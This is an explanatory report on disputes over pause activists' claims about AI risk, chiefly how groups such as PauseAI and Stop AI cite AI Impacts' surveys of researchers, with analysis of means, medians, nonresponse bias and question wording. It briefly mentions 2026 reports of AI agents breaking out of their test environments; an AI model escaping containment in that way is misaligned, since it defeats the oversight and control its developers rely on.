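# Disputes over the accuracy of pause activists' claims about AI risk

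## Who are the pause activists, and which of their claims are disputed?

Pause activists are people and groups who campaign publicly for a halt to the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some want the halt to last until researchers know how to make such systems safe, while others want it to be permanent. The campaign took shape in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. That March, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed a letter asking companies to pause, as Morgan (2026) recounted in the magazine UnHerd. In May, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence warning about extinction.

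Much of the activists' case consists of factual claims about what AI researchers believe, how probable a catastrophe is, how soon it might come, and what present systems can do. Researchers, including some who share the activists' fears, object that some of these claims misreport the evidence. Whether the claims are accurate is a separate question from whether a pause is good policy.

### The terms

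Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. People often give the number without saying what counts as doom or by what date, so two people who both answer 10% may have different events in mind.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Morgan repeats the standard example of failure, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone tells a very powerful machine to make as many paperclips as possible and it eliminates humans in the process.

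Some activists and lawmakers define these terms differently. In its written proposal, the protest group Stop AI defines AGI as a system more intelligent and economically productive than any one human across all domains, which is a much higher bar than matching people at most tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set a lower bar for superintelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the summary of their planned bill defines it as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, which includes much of what others call AGI. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a given year can therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another.

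### The groups and their demands

PauseAI, which began in 2023, is a network of volunteers and local groups coordinated by a non-profit. Its *FAQ* calls on governments to pause the development of superhuman AI under an international treaty that China would also sign. The pause would cover only general-purpose systems more powerful than today's, and would last until developers can build provably safe AI under democratic control. Almost all existing AI would stay legal. PauseAI lobbies politicians and holds lawful protests, and it bars its members from civil disobedience. PauseAI US, a separate organisation that Holly Elmore founded, campaigns for the same goal in the United States.

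Stop AI grew out of a disagreement over that rule. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and started the group in 2024 because they wanted to take direct action. Members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. Their demands also go much further than PauseAI's. Stop AI wants governments to ban AGI permanently and destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It would first outlaw any neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, then lower the limit to 10¹², ten trillion times less. The group accepts that a fast phase-out might cause infrastructure to collapse, but prefers that to extinction. Its public tone has softened a little since members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, in the autumn of 2025. In a remark Morgan quotes, Hall told a student newspaper that people who become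 too frightened "just kind of shut down".

Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, directs its campaign at AI companies. According to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), its one demand is that the chief executive of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing development of frontier models (the most capable of the day) if all the other major laboratories credibly do the same. The group organises marches from one company's office to the next. Trazzi first drew attention with a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London in 2025.

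Pull the Plug is a borderline case. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain around the turn of 2026. Pull The Plug's *About Us* describes the group as neither against technology nor anti-AI, and asks the British government to fund Citizens' Assemblies whose decisions on AI would be binding. Such an assembly might or might not choose a pause. This report includes the group because it marches with PauseAI, though it concentrates on present harms and, unlike PauseAI, uses disruption. In the autumn of 2026 its members burst into a London hotel dinner to shout slogans against the chip maker Nvidia, according to a Guardian report that the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Pull the plug*.

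On its campaign page, ControlAI calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence "by anyone, anywhere" and collects endorsements from people including Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and the campaign around the book also seeks an international agreement to stop work towards superintelligence. The title is a conditional claim about what would follow if someone built superintelligence with anything like present methods, and it gives no probability that anyone will.

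These groups' protests are small. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at the London march of 28 February and called it the largest protest ever held specifically on AI. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put the peak at about 300, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 for the whole day. Estimates varied more for Stop the AI Race's march in San Francisco on 11 July. Financial Express reported about 400 people, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which drew on the San Francisco Chronicle, reported "over 200". On 20 October a newer organisation, Irreplaceable, held a walkout across 50 American cities, with Stop the AI Race among its partners. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office.

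The most recent actions centred on Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, AI researchers and local people protested at its San Francisco headquarters (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). On 2 December, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike at the same building (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). In London, a march by PauseAI's British branch in the second half of the year drew hundreds of people, according to Yeni Şafak.

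Attendance is a poor measure of the activists' reach, however, because far more people see their claims on a screen than at a march. According to the Guardian, one Pull the Plug member's outburst at a London conference got 153,000 likes on Instagram.

### PauseAI's ten Core Positions

Activists make most of their claims on placards and in interviews and posts, but PauseAI has also written a fixed list. *Core Positions* contains ten statements that "every Chapter must adopt" and that any spokesperson should be able to state clearly and confidently. The statements are "stripped of technical detail by design", and a longer document contains the supporting reasoning. PauseAI intends to review them every quarter. Because PauseAI has member groups in 17 countries, any error in the list, or correction to it, would spread widely.

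Only some of the ten positions can be inaccurate. A statement of fact is already true or false, while a forecast will turn out right or wrong later, though critics can already object that the forecaster claims more confidence than the evidence allows. A value judgement can be unwise or unpersuasive, but no survey or experiment will show it to be false. Several positions combine more than one of these kinds of claim.

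| Core Position (shortened) | Kind | What a critic could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems are real and powerful | Fact | Whether the effect on society is already "transformational" |
| 2. AI is the most transformational technology of our time | Mostly forecast | Whether AI soon overtakes the internet in importance |
| 3. Capabilities are advancing rapidly | Fact | Whether progress is accelerating, with no sign of a ceiling |
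| 4. Progress is likely to continue by default | Forecast | Whether progress stalls in the coming years without regulation |
| 5. Uncontrolled AGI poses a catastrophic risk | Conditional forecast | What follows if someone builds AGI before solving alignment |
| 6. Alignment is extremely difficult | Fact and forecast | Whether the problem is unsolved now, and whether it will be in ten years |
| 7. AGI or superintelligence is likely within a decade | Forecast, with a fact about opinion | The date, and whether "many leading experts" share the view |
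| 8. Current risks are real and worsened by speed | Fact, with a value judgement | Whether faster progress aggravates disinformation, bias and job loss |
| 9. Risk management should be rational and proportionate | Value judgement | Nothing |
| 10. Society must make an informed choice | Value judgement resting on a forecast | Whether anyone can guarantee alignment in time |

PauseAI argues in positions 5, 6 and 7 that AGI is probably close, that nobody will know how to align it by then, and that an unaligned AGI threatens civilisation. It concludes in position 10 that the public should decide whether to go on. PauseAI attaches no numbers to these steps. If "likely" in position 7 means at least 50%, and "very likely" in position 6, which refers to alignment staying unsolved for the next decade, means at least 90%, then the chance that AGI arrives within ten years while alignment is still unsolved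 is at least 40% (0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4), however the two events are connected. The list does not include the probability that such a system would cause a catastrophe, and position 5 uses only the word "threat".

The official list is more careful than many of the movement's slogans, since PauseAI never asserts in it that disaster is probable. Position 10 is also easier to defend than it looks. It requires only that nobody can guarantee alignment in time, which could be true even if position 6 is too gloomy about the coming decade. Position 7 fits least well with PauseAI's other material. In its FAQ, parts of which date from the GPT-4 period, PauseAI says that superintelligence might take months or decades to arrive and that "nobody knows for sure". The two views are compatible, but a spokesperson who must deliver position 7 "confidently" will probably give an audience only that one.

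### Four kinds of disputed claim

Some disputes are about what surveys found. In its FAQ, PauseAI reports that AI researchers' estimates of the probability of very bad outcomes had a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%. It then asks readers whether they would board an aeroplane whose engineers "think there's a 14% chance of crashing".

Other disputed claims concern how far experts agree. ControlAI's campaign page is headed by the claim that top AI experts "say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war", but in the statement they signed in 2023, those experts called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

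A larger group of claims is about how likely and how near catastrophe is. Stop AI writes, without qualification, that continued AGI development in China "is going to cause our extinction", and other campaigners have put the likelihood of extinction above 99%. Even journalists can report the dates inconsistently. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning, WLRN quoted him as writing that AI could kill everyone "in a decade", while the Guardian reported him as saying "by the end of the decade", which is about six years earlier.

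The last kind of claim describes what AI systems can do or have done. In a 2025 version of its proposal, Stop AI asserts that AI already performs at the 50th percentile of human experts on AI research and development tasks. The group concludes that systems could begin improving themselves "any moment now". Reports in 2026 of AI agents breaking out of their test environments have given activists much more material for such claims.

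### Three kinds of critic

The most awkward objections for the activists come from safety researchers who agree that advanced AI could end in disaster. Some of them produced the surveys and experiments that activists cite, and they worry about losing credibility. People in AI safety have traditionally worked with laboratories, think tanks and governments, and Morgan notes that concern about being taken seriously made them cautious about public campaigning. In an online exchange that Alistair began in *Alistair's Shortform*, one participant described the usual form of this fear, in which a blockade of OpenAI's offices spreads an inaccurate picture of the problem, images of killer robots take over, and alignment research "look[s] crazy". Some of these researchers are also paid by the companies that a pause would stop, which gives them a financial interest that conflicts with the activists'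 aims.

Researchers who doubt existential risk object to the premise as well as to the figures. Many of them work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions or lost jobs, and they stand to lose attention for this work when legislators spend time on extinction. Transformer describes a long-standing split between "safety" and "ethics" campaigners along this line. In its eighth position, PauseAI in effect replies to these researchers by acknowledging the present harms but calling it a "fundamental error" to address them alone. The split has narrowed in places. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch presents the February march with Pull the Plug as a coalition between the two historically opposed sides.

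People in the industry have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share offering in November 2026, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, CNN, 2025) reports that a network of political committees called Leading the Future had begun buying election advertisements a year earlier, including one aimed at a New York legislator known for supporting AI safety rules. Yet in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind all backed a slower pace of development. President Donald Trump found it suspicious that business leaders would ask for regulation that could ruin them, and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". PauseAI argues instead that because companies normally play down the dangers of what they sell,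 they should be believed when they admit to them.

The activists have an interest in alarming news because it helps them recruit. According to the Guardian, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose from about 100 a week to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The activists also depend on people believing them. A PauseAI leader quoted in ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) wanted the group to go beyond renouncing violence and "just be very trustworthy".

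## What did surveys of AI researchers ask, and what did they find?

The best-known figures on what AI researchers think about extinction come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Katja Grace led every round. Much of the survey is about when machines will reach milestones such as folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel or doing every human job, and only a few questions mention extinction.

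### Who AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts selects experts by publication, inviting researchers who recently published at leading AI venues, regardless of their specialty or their views on risk. In 2022 it invited a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) took part. In 2023 it added four more venues and wrote to everyone whose address it could find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that these invitations reached 18,459 working addresses and drew 2,778 responses (15%). AI Impacts offered each participant $50, or an equivalent reward, for about 16 minutes' work.

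AI Impacts sent out the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. They answered well before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, so the results don't show how researchers reacted to those incidents.

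Choosing people by publication keeps the organisers' opinions out of the selection. But the leading AI companies now publish less at these venues, and AI Impacts thinks these companies' researchers are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round. The survey therefore measures opinion across the research field as a whole, and only partly among the people who build the most capable systems.

### Four ways of asking about disaster

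Every participant in 2023 received a question about how good or bad the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity would be. HLMI is the survey's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% between five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

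AI Impacts also asked each participant one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and use the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause given and in whether there is a deadline.

| Question | Wording that sets it apart | Answers, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
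|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming HLMI exists | 559 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General | "future AI advances causing" the outcome | 149 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the outcome | 162 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year | The general question, plus "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | 655 | 5% | 41% |

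These questions all cover extinction and other outcomes as bad as extinction. The overall-impact question is conditional on someone building HLMI. The general question doesn't have that condition and, like many p(doom) estimates, has no deadline.

### What the researchers answered

In 2023, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who expected more good than bad, 48% still gave extinction-level outcomes a chance of 5% or more. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Most participants seem to have thought a wide range of outcomes was possible, so describing them as simply optimistic or simply alarmed would leave out part of their answers.

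The mean answer to the 100-year question is usually given as 14.4%, against a median (the middle answer) of 5%. In a different survey year, 2022, the overall-impact question also produced a mean of 14% for extremely bad outcomes and a median of 5%. When AI Impacts repeated that question in 2023, the mean fell to 9%, and the share of participants giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Quoting "14%" without naming the question is therefore ambiguous, and may repeat a 2022 result that was lower in the newer survey.

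The 2024 answers were more pessimistic. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% on the general question. On the three direct questions together, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled in a year, but the rest of the data suggest that opinions changed only modestly. In 2023 the general question had a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so the mean rose by only about two points. The share of people giving at least 10% also rose slightly, from about 47% across the three direct questions of 2023 to 51% a year later. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and many choose 5% or 10%. Since just under half of the 2023 answers were 10% or higher, a shift of a few percentage points in that share was enough to move the median from 5%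 to 10%.

Despite concern about extinction, the researchers surveyed were divided on whether AI progress should slow down. In 2023 AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, including 5% who chose "much slower", while 27% preferred the current speed and 39% a faster one. In 2024, 34% chose a slower rate and 34% a faster one, and the share choosing "much slower" rose to 9%. In both years, about 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did.

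In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That question concerned the most capable systems, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress as a whole. A researcher could want both faster progress in medical imaging and a halt to frontier models, so the two results do not measure a trend.

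### One set of answers, three true headlines

An invented example shows how the mean and the median can differ so much. Suppose that ten researchers estimate the probability of disaster as 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15, 25 and 75%. The mean is 14.3%. The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. Four of the ten answers are at least 10%.

A journalist could accurately report that researchers put the risk at 14% on average, that the median researcher puts it at 5%, or that four in ten put it at 10% or more. A sceptical journalist could as accurately report that most put it below 10%.

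The gap between the first two headlines depends heavily on one person's answer. If the researcher who answered 75% had answered 25%, the mean would drop to 9.3%, while the median and the four-in-ten figure would stay the same. The real answers are similarly skewed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. Their mean was more than three times the median.

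Neither figure is wrong. The median describes what a typical researcher believes. The mean weights every researcher's estimate equally, and a policymaker with no reason to trust one researcher over another could reasonably use it. But the mean is a poor description of opinion. In the invented example, nobody believes that the risk is 14%, and seven of the ten believe that it is lower. A writer who gives the mean as what "the average researcher thinks" has confused it with the median.

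### Do the people who answered represent those who did not?

The most serious objection to the surveys is that about 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023, and 90% in 2024, did not respond. This could cause nonresponse bias, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. If researchers who worry about extinction are more likely to take part, the survey will overstate how common the worry is.

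In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which reported the 2023 results, the safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others, a survey could find that 40% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of disaster when the true share was only 20%. For example, AI Impacts might invite 1,000 people, 200 of whom hold that view. If 32% of those 200 and 11% of the other 800 answered, 64 of the 152 responses would come from the worried group. The survey would report 42%, with an ordinary response rate of 15%.

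Grace replied to this and other criticisms in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, which she wrote before publishing the 2024 results. She argues first that 15% is a normal response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but larger mailings had lower rates, and a survey sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. This argument supports the competence of the survey more than the accuracy of its results. Whether the response rate is ordinary or low, bias depends on whether people's reasons for not responding are related to their views.

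Her evidence on who took part is more useful. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, although it linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers. Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey but left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to respond, and only the third mentioned extinction, so few can have left in protest at being asked about it.

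Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information about their careers. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Most of the characteristics they checked had no clear connection with opinions about HLMI. However, the comparison could not include non-respondents' views on extinction, which matter most and may differ completely even between academics of the same age, region and citation count.

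Grace's best answer is that the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5% among participants who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey because of an interest in the question, so it is hard to believe that committed safety researchers produced the 5% median by responding in large numbers. Only 10.3% of all participants said they had given the matter "a great deal" of thought.

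But this test supports only the median, not the other headline figures. Participants who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, so having too many of them in the sample would raise the mean and the share of answers at 10% or above. The size of that effect is unclear because two of the paper's tables conflict. One shows that 71% of the people who had thought most gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. The other gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which would be impossible if 71% of them had answered above 10%. The 71% figure is therefore unreliable until AI Impacts corrects one of the tables.

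The median is also more vulnerable to a general tilt in who took part than Grace suggests. In 2023, 58% of participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 42% gave it less. If the first group was only about 1.4 times as likely to take part as the second (0.58 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 1.4), the true median for all researchers would be on the verge of falling below 5%, or already below it. The survey found differences of that size between industry and academia, so a similar difference between worried and unworried researchers would not be surprising, but there is no direct measurement of it.

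Bias could also have made the published figures slightly too low, because researchers who studied in Asia were less likely to answer and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says such surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

The objection is still a reason to distrust precise figures, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the surveys. Even if Christiano's threefold difference were real, about one AI researcher in five would still put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

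### Did only a few people answer each question?

Critics have also pointed out that far fewer people answered some extinction questions than took part in the survey. Of the 2,778 participants in the 2023 survey, 655 answered the 100-year question, which can make it seem as though three-quarters refused.

This is a misunderstanding, as Grace explains. AI Impacts divides its participants at random so that it can ask more questions without making the survey longer, and the people who did not get the 100-year question got one of the other two. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Because the assignment was random, the 655 are a fair sample of everyone who took part. The finding that 41% gave at least 10% has a sampling margin of error of about four percentage points, which is too small to affect the argument.

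The objection is stronger for the 2022 survey. Only 149 people answered the general question that year, which doubles the margin of error to about eight points. Only 73% of participants finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. Grace's reply about drop-outs relies on the 2023 figure, so it does not apply to 2022. Where the two surveys disagree, the 2023 results deserve more weight.

### How much does the wording matter?

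AI Impacts tests its questions by asking about the same thing in several ways, and the answers about timing differ widely. In 2023 it asked some participants how many years would pass before HLMI had a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years. It asked others for the probability of HLMI by fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. The gap was even larger between two questions that seem to describe almost the same event. Participants expected machines to have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116.

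Answers to the extinction questions look steadier, with between 38% and 51% of participants giving at least a 10% chance. Grace takes this as a sign that the finding is robust. However, the median was 10% for the question about losing control of AI and 5% for the general question, even though a disaster caused by losing control of AI is one kind of AI disaster and so cannot be more probable than the whole category. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain some of the four-point gap in the share giving at least 10%. Mentioning a specific cause may also have made the danger easier to imagine.

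Participants gave extinction or disempowerment an average probability of 16.2% on the general question, but gave extremely bad outcomes an average of only 9% on the overall-impact question, a larger difference than chance could explain. If anything, the second number should be higher, because that question tells people to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. The format is a likely explanation, since someone dividing 100% among five outcomes must take probability away from the others to give more to extinction, while someone asked about extinction alone can write down any number.

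Wording can greatly change non-experts' answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of rare events as examples. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might affect AI researchers, though the researchers' training with numbers may make them less susceptible.

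Of all the objections to the method, this one most weakens confidence in exact figures. The answers are not precise enough to treat 5% as meaningfully different from 10%, or 14% from 9%. Under each wording, though, a large minority of participants, and in one case just over half, gave at least a one in ten chance.

### Money and forecasting ability

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on risks from advanced AI, funded the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A critic might suspect that the organisers wanted alarming results to please these funders. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to flatter anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to participants to reduce bias in the sample, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on this and then slant the answers.

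Her assurance about motives is hard to verify, but readers do not have to rely on it. AI Impacts registered its plans for the 2023 survey and its analysis in advance and released the anonymised answers, so a sceptical statistician can repeat the calculations. A funder's interests could more easily affect which subjects the survey covers. A survey paid for by a labour union might include more questions about wages and fewer about extinction, but that would not make the answers about extinction false.

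Some critics doubt that anyone can put a sensible probability on an unprecedented event, and Grace largely agrees. She calls the answers rough estimates and says the field needs more careful analysis than a survey can offer. Expertise in AI is different from expertise in forecasting, and AI researchers disagree so much that many of them must be far from the truth. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of how likely extinction is, but much better evidence of what researchers believe. Grace argues that this alone has value, because people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

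### Why another survey found only 3%

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question about what concerned them. According to Portfolio, about 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% to 51% gave it a probability of at least 10%. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a researcher can give existential risk a 10% probability and still be more concerned about something else.

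The two results are compatible because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst outcome they consider possible. A researcher might put the chance that AI causes human extinction or disempowerment this century at 10% and be certain that faked videos will disrupt the next election. Asked what worries her most, she may well say faked videos, since they are close at hand and she may be able to do something about them. Even if every researcher ranked extinction second, a count of main concerns would not show that concern.

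In 2024, 83% of participants in the AI Impacts survey said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The shares were 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. Even so, participants gave human extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 10%.

People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so their answers leave out things they believe but rarely think about. When a survey asks for a probability, everyone has to give a number, including people who had never considered the matter. The UCL result is therefore a better guide to what occupies AI researchers from day to day, and the AI Impacts figures to whether they consider catastrophe a real possibility.

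Grace thinks the UCL survey is the weaker of the two. Its response rate was 4%, and the team apparently discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires and did not clearly explain how it chose whom to invite. Grace is judging a rival to her own survey, and a low response rate proves no more against UCL's survey than against hers. But a reader who rejects the AI Impacts figures because only 15% answered cannot consistently accept the UCL figure, which comes from a much smaller fraction of the people invited.

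### Different people, different numbers

Results differ most when surveys question different groups. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions. The AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38%.

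In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed its attendees, who were leading figures in AI safety. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
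| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 15 specialists in existential risk generally, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 524 authors at NeurIPS and ICML, 2019 | An "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI | 2% |
| 1,321 authors at six AI venues, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Authors at the same six venues, 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
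| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The highest median here is about 66 times the lowest, but the choice of respondents accounts for only part of that gap. Tournament participants estimated only the risk of extinction, which excludes a future in which humans survive without power. AI systems also became far more capable in the four years between the tournament and the summit. The medians for the smaller groups are imprecise too. The 95% interval for the tournament's AI specialists runs from about 0.5% to 10%, so their median might easily have been close to that of the general AI researchers.

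The 2019 survey is a closer check on AI Impacts' results because a separate team asked a similar question of researchers who had published at the same two conferences. Its median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, while AI Impacts found 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This difference is much smaller than the gap between superforecasters and safety leaders, but it is another reason not to treat 5% as a fixed figure.

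Selecting respondents by their interest in AI risk can raise the estimates further. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' general question before the speakers began. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from AI Impacts' results largely to the audience having chosen to attend, along with changes in the wording and the more than two years between the surveys.

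Survey organisers also disagree about who counts as an expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 people who had either at least two years in a relevant job, for instance at an AI laboratory or a policy think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Many published computer vision researchers would qualify only for the AI Impacts survey, while a specialist in AI regulation who has never trained a model might qualify only for the 2026 one.

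The surveys cannot show why the people closest to the subject give the highest estimates. Safety researchers may know more about how AI could go wrong, which would be a reason to give their answers extra weight, or they may have entered the field because they were already alarmed, in which case their answers mostly reflect that alarm. Grace and colleagues face the same difficulty with participants who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines. They write that thinking about a subject presumably improves a person's forecasts, but that people who are worried about it also think about it more.

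## Have activists reported the surveys accurately?

Most claims that activists make about AI researchers start from a real survey figure. When activists misreport the figure, they misstate which group of people it describes, what event those people were estimating, or what kind of average it is.

Two well-known versions of the claim date from 2023. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, put one on his website and made it the main argument of a popular talk. Max Tegmark, a physicist whose Future of Life Institute organised that year's letter calling for a pause, gave another in Time magazine. That May, Mathias Sundin quoted both in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, published on the news site Warp News, and called the claim a "factoid", an assumption that people repeat until it passes for fact.

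The other claims in the table come from campaign websites and a press release. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* is on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. PauseAI published its best-known figure in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* and lists more results in *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. Stop AI issued its press release in October 2024.

| Claim | Survey result behind it | What changed | Verdict |
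|---|---|---|---|
| Harris: half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans die out because they cannot control AI | 2022, loss-of-control question: 81 of 162 answers were 10% or more | Respondents became researchers in general, and disempowerment disappeared | Right number, wrong group |
| Tegmark: half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction | Apparently the same | As above, and the loss of control disappeared | Right number, wrong group, vaguer event |
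| If Anyone Builds It: 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 2022, overall-impact question, 559 answers | Authors became "attendees", and the condition that HLMI exists disappeared | Nearly right, but out of date |
| PauseAI: researchers on average see a 14% chance of very bad outcomes once someone builds superintelligence | 2022, overall-impact question: mean 14%, median 5% | HLMI became superintelligence, and the median disappeared | Misleading |
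| PauseAI: researchers' average p(doom) in 2023 was between 14% and 19.4% | 2023, means of the three direct questions | The overall-impact question, with a mean of 9%, disappeared | True but selective |
| Stop AI: experts give a 14–30% chance that building AGI causes extinction | A mean of 14.4% from one survey and a median of 30% from another | Two kinds of average became one range | Wrong |

### "Half of AI researchers"

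Harris's figure comes from the 2022 question about losing control of AI. The median answer was 10%, and Sundin counted 81 people, exactly half of those who answered, who put the probability at 10% or more. Harris had the number right, but he attributed it to AI researchers in general and mentioned extinction without disempowerment. Nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability is for extinction alone. Tegmark also left out the loss of control, so his version reads like a result from the general question, which had a median of 5%.

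The claim became less accurate as people repeated it. In the New York Times, the historian Yuval Noah Harari attributed the result to "over 700 top academics". About that many people took the survey, but only 162 answered this question.

Some of the sharpest objections came from people who worry about AI themselves. On a forum where AI safety is a main subject, one reader of Tegmark's article called its sentence about the survey misleading because the result held only for respondents, who were 17% of the people AI Impacts had contacted. Another agreed that the response rate was worth mentioning, but doubted that a higher one would change the result and suggested a bet on it. In a separate discussion, readers asked a writer to correct the phrase "48% of researchers", and he changed it to begin "In a survey".

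A writer who says "researchers" instead of "respondents" assumes that worried people were no more or less likely to reply than others. Journalists do write "half of voters" after a poll of a thousand people, but polling firms usually weight their samples to match the electorate, and AI Impacts knew much less about the 83% who did not reply. If Christiano's threefold difference in willingness to reply applied here, half of the respondents would correspond to only a quarter of all researchers, because 25 worried people in every 100 would send as many replies as the other 75.

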